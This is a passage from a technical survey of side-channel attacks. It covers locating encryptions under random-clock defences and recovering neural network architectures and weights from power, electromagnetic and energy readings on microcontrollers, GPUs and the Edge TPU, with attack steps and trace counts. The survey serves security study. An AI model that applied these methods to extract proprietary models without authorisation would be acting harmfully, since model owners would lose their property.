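These numbers are hard to reconcile with a later result from the same laboratory. Galli tested his Rabbit module with 561 frequencies from 5 to 75 MHz and, again, about 41 changes per encryption. CPA failed with 10 million traces. Template and neural-network attacks trained on 256,000 traces did little better than guessing. On average they ranked the correct value of a key byte below 102nd out of 256, compared with about 128th by chance. The clocks in the two tests were very similar, so the difference in results probably comes from the attacks that followed. The figure of 74 shows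 that an attacker can sometimes recover a key soon after locating the encryptions, but not that locating them generally defeats a random clock.

### Comparison with other locators

Galli, Chiari and Zoni also ran earlier locators on their traces and reported hit rates of 0%, 879% and 1,637%. A true hit rate cannot exceed 100%, so the two higher figures must include many false alarms. According to Galli, the matched filter and the semi-automatic method missed every encryption.

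The comparison favoured Hound because the earlier methods were not designed for a changing clock. Barenghi and colleagues designed theirs to handle interruptions from an operating system, Trautmann and colleagues to work without a template, and Chiari and colleagues to handle random delays. The failure of these methods confirms that a random clock breaks their assumptions, but it gives little evidence about which parts of Hound's design explain its success.

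A later, more informative test by the same group uses Chameleon, a dataset of 2,560 traces that the group published in 2025. In these traces, AES encryptions alternate with other programs, either without a defence or under one of four hiding defences. Galli reports results on Chameleon for the random-delay locator and the 2024 and 2025 versions of Hound. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of encryptions missed, followed by the false-alarm rate.

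| Locator | No defence | Random delays | Random clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiari and colleagues | 0.22%, 0.59% | 3.08%, 0% | 4.40%, 6.76% |
| Hound, 2024 version | 0.01%, 0.11% | 1.15%, 0.13% | 0.06%, 0.73% |
| Hound, 2025 version | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The random-delay locator found more than 95% of the encryptions under a random clock, a defence its designers had not considered. Chameleon records where each encryption starts and ends, so training no longer depends on visible idle instructions. This may explain much of the improvement. Hound does outperform the older network, but by much less than the 2024 comparison suggests.

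The dataset also proved harder than the group's earlier tests. The random-delay locator missed 3% of encryptions here, whereas it had found all of them in earlier tests with random delays. One reason may be that errors appear when the window slides along a continuous trace. In the 2025 version, the network for random delays labelled more than 99.9% of separate test windows correctly but visibly confused noise with encryption starts on whole traces.

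To handle such errors, the 2025 version also marks where each encryption ends, pairs each start with an end, and discards unpaired starts. Its IoU under the random clock is 88.2%, lower than in 2024, but the two figures are not comparable because the 2025 figure includes errors at the end point.

Small error rates matter because the attacker must match each encryption to its input. If a locator makes an error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each encryption, the chance of at least one error in $T$ encryptions is

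$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

For an error rate of 0.05%, Galli estimates the risk of at least one error at 0.7% in an attack that needs 14 encryptions and 5.1% in one that needs 104. The same formula gives 43% for the 1,125 encryptions that CPA needed in the easiest random-delay test. Early errors do the most damage because they shift all the later matches. Galli considers an error rate of zero impractical outside the laboratory, although some of his own results show one.

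No independent replication of Hound appears to have been published. The 2025 version and the Chameleon dataset both come from the Politecnico di Milano group that built the original. Rabbit, the group's newest defence, aims to prevent key recovery, and Galli evaluated whether it did that, not whether an attacker could locate the encryptions. Hound's success on a nearly identical clock suggests that an attacker could locate them.

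### What Hound presupposes

The attacker needs a clone, a second device identical to the target, and must be able to run chosen programs on it. Under the threat model, the attacker cannot switch off the clone's random clock or alter its hardware. The group collected 262,144 traces to train the 2024 version.

The attacker must also know when each encryption starts on the clone. Galli suggests changing the clone's program so that it signals the start on an output pin, or probing the device. Hound therefore needs no trigger on the target, but it still needs an equivalent on the clone.

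The experiments used the same physical device as both clone and target. Galli calls this common simplification unrealistic, because a network can learn the peculiarities of one device and then do worse on another. Galli, Guarisco and colleagues successfully transferred templates between two Artix-7 chips, which suggests that the problem may be small for chips of that family. However, their test used steady clocks and involved recovering keys rather than locating a cipher. Galli's aims for future work include making Hound work on unfamiliar devices without full retraining.

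Finally, the attacker must know which operation to look for, and the target must perform it many times. The researchers trained a separate network for each cipher and gave the clean-up step that cipher's average duration. Ciphers suit this approach because they run the same short program for every block of data.

Hound uses a neural network to locate ciphers, and neither the 2024 test nor the later ones tried to locate the layers of a neural network running on the chip. Other researchers have tried to locate layers with different methods, mostly without a deliberately randomised clock.

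## How published attacks find layers and recover the architecture

A layer boundary is the point in a trace where the chip finishes one layer of the network and begins the next. An attacker who finds every boundary can count the layers and examine each segment separately to work out that layer's type and size. This definition suits microcontrollers, which usually compute one layer at a time, but fits other hardware less well.

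### When a boundary exists

Compilers often fuse neighbouring layers, so that a convolution and the ReLU after it run as one operation, with no boundary between them in the trace. In the GPU study *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, the hardware ran convolution, activation and pooling (which shrinks an image by summarising small patches) as separate steps, and the attack labelled each one. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) attacked a different chip and treated the activation function as a property of the layer before it. A boundary therefore separates operations that the hardware runs separately, and these may not match the layers in the designer's diagram. Kurian and colleagues suggest that owners could combine layers to confuse an attacker, though this would mean modifying the software library that runs the network.

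Some networks branch, so that several layers take their input from the same place. If the chip computes the branches simultaneously, their stretches of the trace overlap, and one layer's end no longer coincides with the next one's start. If the chip computes the branches in turn, the layers do not overlap, but the trace shows only their order and not which layer feeds which. The attack in the GPU study assumes that each step feeds the next, and it cannot handle complicated branching.

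Layers are hardest to find on dataflow chips, where each layer has its own circuit and passes its output to the next. When the first input arrives, the layers start up in turn. Once every circuit has data, all the layers work at the same time on different inputs, and the trace shows no boundaries between them.

### Patterns, durations and memory traffic

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues recorded the electromagnetic emission of two commercial microcontrollers running small, fully connected networks (*CSI Neural Network*, 2018; published at USENIX Security as *CSI NN*, 2019). The largest network had three hidden layers, with six, five and five neurons. Each neuron produced a recognisable block in the trace, a run of multiplications followed by an activation function, so the researchers could count the neurons by eye. Layers were harder to tell apart because they all consist of the same blocks,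 and small differences at the boundaries allowed only low-confidence guesses.

The researchers used CPA to determine whether a neuron was in the first or second hidden layer. A neuron in the first layer multiplies its weights by the network's inputs, whereas a neuron in the second multiplies them by the first layer's outputs. The researchers made predictions under both assumptions, and the correct one gave the higher correlation. This test requires the earlier layer's outputs, so the attacker must already have recovered that layer's weights and activation function. The attacker therefore recovers the architecture and the weights together, one layer at a time.

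The researchers identified the activation function from how long it took to run. On the simpler microcontroller, ReLU took 6 microseconds on average, while tanh and sigmoid, two S-shaped functions, took 185 and 189. Softmax, which turns the outputs of the last layer into probabilities, took 814. The averages for tanh and sigmoid are 2% apart and their ranges overlap, so the researchers distinguished them by how the duration varied with the input.

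Memory traffic is another cue, because a layer often stores its results in memory for the next layer to load. *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that used it. In 2018 Hua and colleagues recovered the structure of a small network on an FPGA from its pattern of memory accesses. In 2020 DeepSniffer combined electromagnetic traces with eavesdropping on data connections to work out how much a GPU was reading and writing. Both required physical access to the machine.

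### Pauses on a graphics processor

The GPU study relied on the pauses between a graphics processor's steps. The processor has to finish one step before it begins the next, and its power draw falls sharply while it synchronises. The researchers recorded the resulting magnetic signal from commercial Nvidia cards with a $3 sensor. They trained a recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, to label every sample with the step that produced it, so a change of label marks a boundary.

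The network labelled 96.8% of samples correctly, but three quarters of the samples came from convolutions, which are long and easy to recognise. It found only 51% of the samples that belonged to sigmoid functions. A fairer measure compares the whole recovered sequence of steps, $s'$, with the true sequence, $s$:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{L(s', s)}{|s|}$$

Here $L$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other, and $|s|$ is the length of the true sequence. The average error rate over 64 test networks was 0.118, and 40 of the 64 recovered sequences were exactly right.

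The researchers also estimated the dimensions of each layer and adjusted the estimates so that every layer's output size matched the next layer's input size. They rebuilt seven well-known networks this way and trained them from scratch. The copies performed about as well as the originals. The copy of ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network, classified 91.9% of test images correctly, compared with 91.6% for the original. This method achieves approximate extraction without recovering any weights, but it assumes that the thief has the owner's training data.

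Training on one card worked almost as well for a second card of the same model. When the training set did not include the target card's model, the share of samples labelled correctly ranged from 61.3% to 93.9% across six cards.

### DeepTheft and other attacks through software readings

Gao and colleagues needed no physical access. They ran a program on the same machine as the target network, as an attacker might on a shared cloud server, and used it to collect the Intel processor's built-in energy readings. Operating systems had already blocked ordinary users from these readings, but Docker, a popular tool for running programs in isolation, still exposed them.

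The readings came only 1,000 times a second, compared with 47,000 for the magnetic sensor. A small layer might cover only one or two samples, so no boundaries were visible. The researchers trained a neural network to divide a trace into stretches and label each with a layer type. They trained it on 50,000 traces from 10,000 architectures, then tested the attack on 1,152 others. Networks in the whole collection had between 2 and 152 layers.

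The recovered sequences were 99.75% accurate on average, where accuracy is one minus the error rate defined above. When Gao and colleagues trained both their own network and the GPU study's on traces from only 500 architectures, theirs reached 96.2% accuracy and the GPU study's reached 54.5%.

The amount of energy data in each stretch then revealed the layer's size. A convolution's filters are its grids of weights, each of which produces one channel, or layer of values, in the output. The number of multiplications is

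$$M = B \times \left(C_{\text{in}} K^2\right) \times \left(C_{\text{out}} H W\right)$$

where $B$ is the number of images in the batch, $C_{\text{in}}$ the number of input channels, $K$ the width of a filter, $C_{\text{out}}$ the number of filters, and $H$ and $W$ the height and width of the output. The attack estimates $M$ from the trace and solves for $C_{\text{out}}$. For example, suppose one image with 64 channels passes through filters of width 3 and gives an output of 56 by 56. Each filter then needs about 1.8 million multiplications. If the trace suggests 220 million in total, there are about 122 filters, which the attack rounds to the nearest power of two, 128. Most popular networks use powers of two, but the attack would also read a layer with 100 filters as having 128.

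Accuracy dropped to 59.8% when the attack was tested on a different Intel processor model from the one used for training. Retraining with traces from 100 architectures brought it back to 97.6%. A heavy competing workload reduced accuracy to 46.7%.

Gao and colleagues also replaced the energy readings with readings of the processor's clock frequency, which ordinary frequency scaling was adjusting as the network ran. On this processor, they identified the architecture from the clock readings with 99.04% accuracy, almost as high as with the energy readings.

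Later research extended software readings to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) inferred a transformer's layers and attention heads, the parallel units that relate parts of its input to one another, from power and temperature readings available to an ordinary user of a GPU. They used the recovered architectures to prepare adversarial examples, which fooled the target models more than 93% of the time on average. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that recovers a language model's generated text from electromagnetic traces, but not its architecture.

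### TPUXtract: templates built during the attack

Kurian and colleagues attacked the Google Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator for cameras and other small devices. Google has not published the chip's internal design. The attacker has physical access to the device, knows which software library runs the networks, and can run other networks on the same device. They also feed the target network random inputs of the right size but do not need to see its outputs.

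The goal was to recover each layer's hyperparameters, the settings that define it. For a convolution, these are the number and width of the filters, the stride (how far a filter moves at each step), the padding (whether the chip adds a border to the image) and the activation function. For pooling, they include the patch size and whether the layer takes the maximum or the average. For a fully connected layer, they are the number of neurons and the activation function.

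The attack works through the network from the first layer to the last:

1. The attacker runs the target network and records a trace.
2. The attacker runs a one-layer network for every combination of settings on a list and records each trace as a template.
3. The attacker slides each template along the beginning of the target's trace and calculates Pearson's correlation at each position. The best match identifies both the layer's settings and its starting point.
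4. The attacker keeps that first layer, adds every candidate for the second layer in turn, and repeats the comparison. The process continues until the target's trace contains no further layers.

The attack therefore locates and identifies a layer in a single operation. Like Barenghi and colleagues' matched filter, it does not compensate for stretching.

The attacker has to build new templates at every stage because a layer's trace depends on the size of its input, which the earlier layers determine. Kurian and colleagues compared identical pooling layers in two networks, one where the preceding convolution had 8 filters and one where it had 32. The pooling traces differed greatly because the second layer processed four times as many channels.

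### The contrast with classifiers trained in advance

According to Kurian and colleagues, this dependence defeats attacks that train a classifier beforehand. Their list contains 5,528 possible layers, of which 5,000 are fully connected. A classifier that treated every combination of two layers as a separate class would need $5{,}528^2$ (about 31 million) classes, and one for $k$ layers would need $5{,}528^k$. Building templates during the attack reduces the work to $5{,}528 \times k$ comparisons. This takes about three hours per layer, or three and a half days for a 28-layer network and a month for a 242-layer one.

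The calculation exaggerates the problem for classifiers, because earlier layers affect a layer's trace mainly through the size of the data they pass on, and many combinations of layers produce the same size. Kurian and colleagues also state that attacks trained in advance fail on any configuration absent from their training set. This is too strong for the GPU study and DeepTheft, which both recovered many architectures absent from their training data. It is true of some earlier attacks, including one on an Nvidia edge device, described in Kurian and colleagues' review of the field, that worked only if the target was a model the attacker already knew.

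Those two attacks could do so because the new architectures combined familiar kinds of layers. A classifier cannot output a layer type or filter width that it has no label for. TPUXtract can likewise choose only from its list, but extending the list requires only more templates, whereas a classifier needs new training data and retraining.

### What the 99.91% figure measures

Kurian and colleagues tested the attack on 18 networks that Google's Coral project had published for the Edge TPU. The networks included versions of MobileNet, Inception and ResNet for classifying images, and others for detecting objects, outlining them and estimating people's poses. The smallest had 28 layers and the largest 242.

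The accuracy for each network is again one minus the error rate, but here the sequence consists of hyperparameters, not just layer types. The attack recovered 14 of the 18 networks without a mistake and scored between 99.4% and 99.7% on the other four, for an average of 99.91% over all 18. In MobileNet V2, it got one of 308 hyperparameters wrong, reading a fully connected layer of 965 neurons as having 963. An error this small lowers the accuracy as much as a large one would.

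The sequences differ, so the figure is not directly comparable with DeepTheft's 99.75% for layer types. It also leaves out part of the architecture. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers add or join the outputs of two earlier layers. The trace shows these layers, and one of their inputs is the layer just before them, but it does not show where the other input comes from. The researchers assumed that the attacker would guess these connections correctly.

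They did find a way to identify the inputs of an addition. Setting the weights of both input layers to zero weakens the signal from the addition. But this requires tampering with the target network, which they left outside the scope of the attack. It also did not work for layers that join outputs without adding them.

The published list of settings also seems too short for the networks in the test. It starts at a filter width of 2, but the standard MobileNet and ResNet designs contain many filters of width 1. The researchers say an attacker can extend the list, so they presumably did so themselves and searched more than 5,528 candidates per layer.

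### Dataflow accelerators

Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, studied a chip that runs all the layers at once. They used FINN, a tool that generates dataflow accelerators, to build a five-layer network for recognising handwritten digits on an FPGA. A sensor circuit on the same FPGA measured the power draw, as an attacker's circuit might on a shared cloud machine.

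Their attack assumes that the attacker already knows the network, and recovers two properties of the hardware, folding and quantisation. Folding determines how many units work on a layer in parallel, and quantisation is the number of bits the chip uses for each value. An attacker needs such information to predict the chip's power draw during weight extraction.

The traces have no layer boundaries, but they contain a repeating pattern whose frequency rises in proportion to the amount of parallel work. The researchers built eight versions of the accelerator, with four levels of folding and either 4 or 6 bits, and recorded 800 traces of each. They used 5,120 traces for training and 1,280 for testing. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of samples that vary most, reduced each trace from about 129,000 samples to at most 50 numbers.

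The better of their two classifiers identified the folding from a single trace 99.7% of the time and the number of bits 93.7% of the time. Guessing would have given 25% and 50%. Averaging four traces, each from a different input, raised the results to 100% and 99.9%. Traces from different inputs can be averaged because neither property depends on the input. Analysing one trace took less than half a second, compared with about 110 seconds for an earlier technique.

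A dataflow design can therefore hide the boundaries between layers and still leak information about how the chip works. The classifiers in this test only had to choose among eight known versions of a single small network, so the results do not extend to recovering an unknown architecture.

### How each attack found the start of inference

An attacker also needs to know when inference starts, meaning when the network as a whole begins to run. Attackers in the published work had different amounts of help in finding this point.

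| Attack | Target | What marked the start of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Commercial microcontrollers | Start and stop signals from the device |
| *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* | Commercial Nvidia graphics cards | No trigger; the attacker submitted the query |
| Gao and colleagues | Commercial Intel processor | No trigger; the attacker submitted the query |
| Kurian and colleagues | Commercial Google Edge TPU | A trigger signal from an output pin, refined by a pattern detector |
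| Lomet and colleagues | Research design on an FPGA | Recording began with the accelerator, but the researchers discarded the start-up phase |

In the GPU study, the researchers created an artificial spike before each inference, but only to match the training traces with a log of the steps. Both attacks without a trigger used large batches of images, which kept the processor busy for a long time. Gao and colleagues note that the energy trace of an inference is easy to distinguish from an idle machine's.

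On the Edge TPU, Kurian and colleagues found that recordings triggered by an output pin alone were misaligned and contained irrelevant activity. They added equipment that recognised a characteristic pattern in the emission and started each recording at the same point in the computation. They could set up the output pin because their development board ran their own software.

Lomet and colleagues discarded the start-up phase because a remote attacker would be unlikely to catch it. Fewer layers are active during start-up, so the signal is less noisy and would be easier to attack. Their results therefore do not depend on knowing when inference began, although their sensor did share the accelerator's clock.

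## How published attacks recover weights, and how many traces they need

Recovering weights with CPA requires more precise alignment than finding layers, because a layer spans a long stretch of the trace while CPA targets single moments. A weight's effect is easiest to isolate when the chip overwrites one partial sum with the next, and the attacker has to compare that moment across thousands or millions of traces. On one of the graphics processors that Horvath and colleagues attacked in *BarraCUDA*, the network's first layer took about 40 microseconds, or 37,000 clock cycles. An alignment error of one cycle would barely change where that layer seems to begin, but it could put the measurement on the wrong operation.

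### Why attackers recover the weights in order

Each partial sum is $z_i = z_{i-1} + w_i x_i$, starting from $z_0 = 0$, so the Hamming distance model predicts a power draw at step $i$ of

$$h_i = \text{HW}(z_{i-1} \oplus z_i)$$

To calculate $h_i$ for a guess of $w_i$, the attacker must know the input $x_i$ and the previous partial sum $z_{i-1}$, which depends on all the earlier weights. The attacker therefore recovers $w_1$ first, uses it to calculate $z_1$, and then recovers $w_2$.

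The same applies from layer to layer, as in Batina and colleagues' attack, because each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs. Qaiss and colleagues point out that an error in one weight can therefore spoil the predictions for later ones. The order matters only for the analysis, because one set of traces recorded with known inputs can serve for every weight.

Attacking the finished sum instead would not require an order, but it would require far too many guesses. A filter with nine 8-bit weights has $2^{72}$ possible combinations, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Recovering the weights one at a time requires $9 \times 256 = 2{,}304$ guesses.

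The easiest target is the first weight of the first layer, because the previous sum is zero and the attacker supplies the input. *Guess My Weight* describes a template attack that recovered all 32 bits of one such weight from a microcontroller running a small network. With templates built from 50,000 traces, the attack recovered the exact weight in 99% of attempts using 171 traces of the target, and in all attempts using 263. About 97% of the wrong candidates ranked below the true weight within ten traces. The hardest to rule out were fractions of the true weight, such as a half or a quarter, because their floating-point products have the same fraction bits as the true product and differ only in the exponent.

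These figures come from favourable conditions. The chip ran at 7.37 MHz, a trigger signal marked the start of inference, and the researchers built and tested the templates on the same board.

### BarraCUDA on two graphics processors

BarraCUDA, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, was the first physical side-channel attack to recover weights from a GPU. It targeted two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for products such as robots and cameras. The boards ran EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network with millions of parameters.

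The researchers first studied a board identical to the target, running the same architecture with their own weights. They analysed the compiled software to learn which partial sums it computes. To find when each sum leaks, they compared traces in which one weight stayed fixed with traces in which it varied. They then ran CPA on electromagnetic traces of the target. For 16-bit weights, they tested all 35,330 values between −5 and 5.

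Neither board had a deliberate timing defence, but the clock was unstable and the traces contained a lot of jitter. A single shift of the whole trace could not align the moments when the different weights leaked. The researchers also tried elastic alignment, which stretches and compresses traces until their patterns match. This helped them find the leaking moments but weakened the leakage, so for the attack they went back to the raw traces and shifted them to align each moment separately.

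| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| GPU cores | 128 | 1,024 |
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Time spent recording | 10 days | 1 day |
| Traces needed per weight | up to 20 million | about 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
| Layers attacked | first two | first |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

The 9,564 parameters are well under 1% of the network. The researchers give the 9,564 figure in their summary of results, but elsewhere they describe extracting "a kernel", meaning a single filter, from the first two layers, so it is unclear whether they attacked all the parameters individually.

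On the Orin Nano, the attack stopped at the first layer because a single instruction multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds all four products to the running total. The first layer had only one input channel, so each total depended on one new weight. In later layers, each total depends on four new weights, which raises the number of guesses from 256 to $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion.

Computing time also limits extraction. Recovering one 16-bit weight took six minutes once the traces were aligned, so a million weights would take about 11 years if processed one after another. The work can be divided among many machines, and Horvath and colleagues judge that a well-funded company or state could extract a full model, though they lack the resources to do so themselves.

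They also expected deeper layers to need no more traces than the first two, but later simulations by Qaiss and colleagues contradict this. BarraCUDA could not test the prediction on a working network because its target's weights were random, not trained.

### Parallel units that share an input

How parallel hardware affects CPA depends on what the other units are doing. In a cipher chip, parallel circuits usually process different data, so their power draw is unrelated to the attacker's prediction and its effect averages out over enough traces.

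Brosch and colleagues studied a design in which each unit computes one neuron of a fully connected layer. All the units receive the same input at the same moment and multiply it by different weights, so their power draws rise and fall together. When the input is zero, for example, no partial sum changes in any unit. The other units' activity is therefore related to the attacker's prediction and can make a wrong weight appear correct.

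In their simulation, the correlation for the correct weight fell as they added units, then levelled off between 0.39 and 0.53, depending on which step of the sum they attacked. With about 15 units, some wrong guesses scored higher than the correct one. More traces would not solve this, because the simulation had no measurement noise to average out.

The limit was lower on a real chip, an FPGA running the design with 8-bit weights and a 1 MHz clock. With one unit, about 20,000 traces were enough to recover the first two weights together, though the correct pair's correlation of 0.79 was only slightly above the best wrong pair's 0.77. With eight units, 100,000 traces did not reveal any unit's weights. The results were similar with weights from a network trained to recognise handwritten digits.

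These limits apply to measurements of the whole chip's power draw and to units that share an input. Brosch and colleagues contrast their design with a nine-unit array that Yoshida and colleagues attacked in 2020. The units in that array processed different inputs, so the other units' activity behaved like ordinary noise and CPA recovered the weights. A local probe would also avoid the problem, but Brosch and colleagues suggest it would have to isolate four or fewer units on this FPGA.

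When BarraCUDA's target processed 16 images together instead of one, the number of threads rose fourteenfold, but 500,000 traces were still enough to recover a weight. The chip could issue instructions to only a limited number of threads at a time, so most of the extra threads had to wait.

### Kraken and the reuse of weights

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked Tensor Cores, the parts of newer Nvidia GPUs that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Most large networks use Tensor Cores, which do more work in parallel than the general-purpose cores that BarraCUDA attacked.

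The researchers improved the leakage model. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, which normally execute the same instruction together. BarraCUDA predicted the power draw of one thread and treated the others as noise. Kraken's model adds up the predicted bit flips in every register of the group whose value depends on the guessed weight:

$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \text{HD}(s_k, s'_k)$$

Here $s_k$ and $s'_k$ are the old and new values in register $k$, and HD is the Hamming distance between them. In the experiment, $n$ was 16, because the hardware multiplied each weight by 16 different inputs at once.

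In Brosch and colleagues' design, the parallel units apply different weights to one input, which makes the attack harder. The 16 multiplications in Kraken's model apply one weight to different inputs, so they all help test the same guess at that weight. Registers that depend on other weights still add noise, which the researchers limited by using a probe close to the chip.

The target was a two-layer network on a Jetson Orin Nano. Its first layer had 32 filters of nine 8-bit weights each, and the attack recovered all 288 weights. The paper gives two figures for the average number of traces needed, 300,000 and 100,000, without explaining the difference.

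Horvath and colleagues compare these figures with the millions of traces that BarraCUDA needed. That comparison overstates Kraken's improvement, because BarraCUDA needed millions mainly for 16-bit weights on the older board. For 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano, it averaged about 300,000. Matching that number was still an advance, because Kraken attacked hardware that was more parallel and ran at a higher clock frequency.

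Kraken's second improvement relies on a network applying the same weight many times during one inference. A convolutional filter does so at every position in the image, so a single trace contains many moments that depend on the same weight. The researchers combined the measurements from two or three of these moments and tested each guess of the weight against the combination. With three, they recovered a weight from about 10,000 traces, but they showed this for only one weight and did not report an average.

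Attacks on masked ciphers also combine several moments in a trace, but here each moment leaks the weight on its own, so combining them only reduces the number of traces needed.

The method needs the traces to be well aligned at every moment it combines. The GPU's scheduling varied slightly, so the researchers averaged the signal over a few neighbouring clock cycles. This handled an ordinary GPU's small timing variations, but they did not test the method against a defence designed to cause larger ones.

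The attack also required the researchers to choose the inputs. Each Tensor Core result combined four weights, so they set three of the four matching inputs to zero, leaving only one weight to affect the result. An attacker can do this in the first layer of an image-recognition network, but can't directly set the inputs to deeper layers because they come from earlier layers. A language model first converts text into stored lists of numbers, which the attacker can't set freely either. *Kraken* also reports weight-related leakage from a language model at a distance, but the researchers do not consider that attack practical yet.

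Parallelism is therefore a strong obstacle to attacks that measure a chip's total power draw, but a weaker one when the attacker can place a probe nearby and predict the activity of many threads. Kraken showed this for the first layer of a small network, with inputs chosen to simplify the sums.

### Reading which neurons are active

Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, used emissions to learn whether a neuron was active and then calculated its weights from the answers. A neuron with a ReLU activation function is active when its weighted sum is positive and inactive when it is negative. An input that makes the sum exactly zero is called a critical point, and it satisfies the equation

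$$\sum_i w_i x_i + b = 0$$

The attacker knows the input, so each critical point gives one equation for the unknown weights and bias. The method recovers a neuron in four steps:

1. The attacker tries random inputs until one makes the neuron active and another leaves it inactive.
2. The attacker tests the input halfway between them and keeps the half of the interval in which the neuron changes state. Repeating this closes in on a critical point.
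3. The attacker collects at least as many critical points as the neuron has weights and solves the equations.
4. The solution gives the weights only up to a common factor. The attacker fixes its size arbitrarily and works out its sign using the next layer.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, and the attacker finds critical points at (1, 1) and (2, 3). The equations are $w_1 + w_2 + b = 0$ and $2w_1 + 3w_2 + b = 0$, so $w_2$ and $b$ both equal $-w_1/2$. The weights could be 2 and −1 with a bias of −1, or any multiple of these numbers. The attacker can choose the size of the multiple freely, because halving the next layer's weights on this neuron compensates for doubling its output. They must still find the sign, since reversing it would swap the neuron's active and inactive states.

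The method still proceeds layer by layer, but it only needs the emissions to show whether each ReLU input is positive or negative, rather than correlating guesses of a weight with the signal. The researchers tested this on a microcontroller whose ReLU code took the same time for positive and negative numbers. A trigger signal around each ReLU computation aligned the traces, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into two groups without training examples from a second device. A single trace gave the right state 85.9% of the time. A majority vote over repeated runs with the same input raised this above 99% with 7 traces and above 99.9% with 13.

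Finding one critical point takes about 40 readings, all of which must be correct, so even a small error rate per reading produces many wrong points. At 85.9% accuracy per reading, only $0.859^{40}$, or 0.2%, of the critical points would be correct. At 99.9% accuracy, the share rises to 96.1%, but a neuron with thousands of inputs would still have many wrong equations.

Coqueret and colleagues extracted two whole image classifiers, assuming that each reading took one trace and was always correct. A fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters took about 67 million queries, and a shortened version of MobileNet with 5,234 parameters took about 400,000. With 13 traces per reading, these numbers would rise to about 870 million and 5 million.

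The copies agreed with the originals on 93.2% and 88.4% of test images respectively. Most of the disagreement came from the final layer, which has no ReLU and therefore no critical points, so the researchers trained a replacement using the original network's answers. When they combined the extracted layers of the shortened MobileNet with its true final layer, agreement rose to 99.56%. At least 90% of the adversarial examples prepared on the imperfect copies also fooled the originals.

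### No complete extraction so far

According to Qaiss and colleagues, no earlier attack had recovered the parameters of every layer of a trained network of realistic depth and complexity from an edge device. Among the nearest results, Batina and colleagues' early work on microcontrollers used very small networks, BarraCUDA and Kraken recovered the parameters of at most two layers, and Coqueret and colleagues assumed perfect readings and retrained the last layer. Qaiss and colleagues also describe fault-injection attacks on larger networks, including ResNet-34, but these interfere with the device and recover only some of the weights' bits, so the attacker must estimate the rest by training.

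In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues point out that many developers adapt a public model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of additional weights. An attacker who knows the public model needs to recover only those weights. The researchers have not yet extracted a complete set of them, and they still describe recovering all the layers of a network as challenging, largely because of the computation it requires. Qaiss and colleagues could not fully recover one common 21-layer network even from noise-free simulated traces, so computing power and measurement noise are not the only obstacles.

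## Where the comparison with ciphers fails

Attacks on weights treat the network as a cipher and its weights as the key. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) argue that the two problems are closely related, because a secret key determines how a cipher turns inputs into outputs, and secret weights do the same for a network. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand attackers who choose the inputs. Network designers aim for accuracy and rarely consider such attackers, so it would be surprising if networks resisted them. Their attack used only inputs and outputs, with no traces. It removed layers one at a time, much as a cryptanalyst works through the rounds of a cipher, and recovered a network of about 100,000 parameters with roughly 3 million queries.

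To carry the comparison over to power analysis, an attacker has to assume five things:

1. The structure of the computation is public, and only the key or the weights are secret.
2. The secret is short and random.
3. The device repeats the same operation with the same secret.
4. Each step mixes its inputs thoroughly, so a slightly wrong guess gives a very different result.
5. Only exact recovery counts as success.

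AES meets all five conditions, but a trained neural network does not fully meet any of them. Some of these differences help the attacker.

### A simulation without noise

Qaiss and colleagues used simulation to measure the effect of these differences. For every weight, each simulated trace contained the exact number of bits that flip when the chip updates the partial sum. The traces were noiseless and perfectly aligned, and the attacker knew the architecture. The attack recovered the weights in order and used its earlier results, including any mistakes, to predict later sums. The researchers left out the parameters of the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale values between other layers, so a real attacker would have more to recover.

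The main target was a trained network that uses 16-bit floating-point numbers and sorts small colour images into ten categories with 84.45% accuracy. The attacks also targeted VGG-11 and ResNet-18, two well-known image-recognition networks.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Goal | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES, first round | 1 | 16 | Exact key | Fewer than 10 |
| Eight-layer network | 8 | About 550,000 | Exact weights | More than 150,000 |
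| Eight-layer network | 8 | About 550,000 | Original accuracy | About 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | Original accuracy | About 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | Original accuracy | More than 200,000 |

An AES key byte has 8 bits, and the number of 1s in a random byte carries about 2.5 bits of information, so four perfect readings of that number contain enough information to identify the key byte. The same traces can be used for all 16 bytes of the key.

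The number of weights explains little of the difference between the networks. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number, but ResNet-18 needs at least ten times as many traces.

### A structure that may itself be secret

AES is a published standard, so finding an encryption in a trace discloses nothing about the key. Hound's results matter only because they prepare for key recovery. Finding a network's layers, however, discloses part of its architecture. *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on networks by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), describes the architecture as the first secret an attacker wants and the basis for recovering the weights. A defence that prevents an attacker from recovering anything beyond the location of the computation would fully protect an AES key but still expose part of a network's architecture.

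The value of the architecture depends on the network. According to the survey, most deployed networks follow common designs, so the architecture alone may be worth little to a competitor. However, some owners also use publicly available weights, which an attacker who recognises the design can download.

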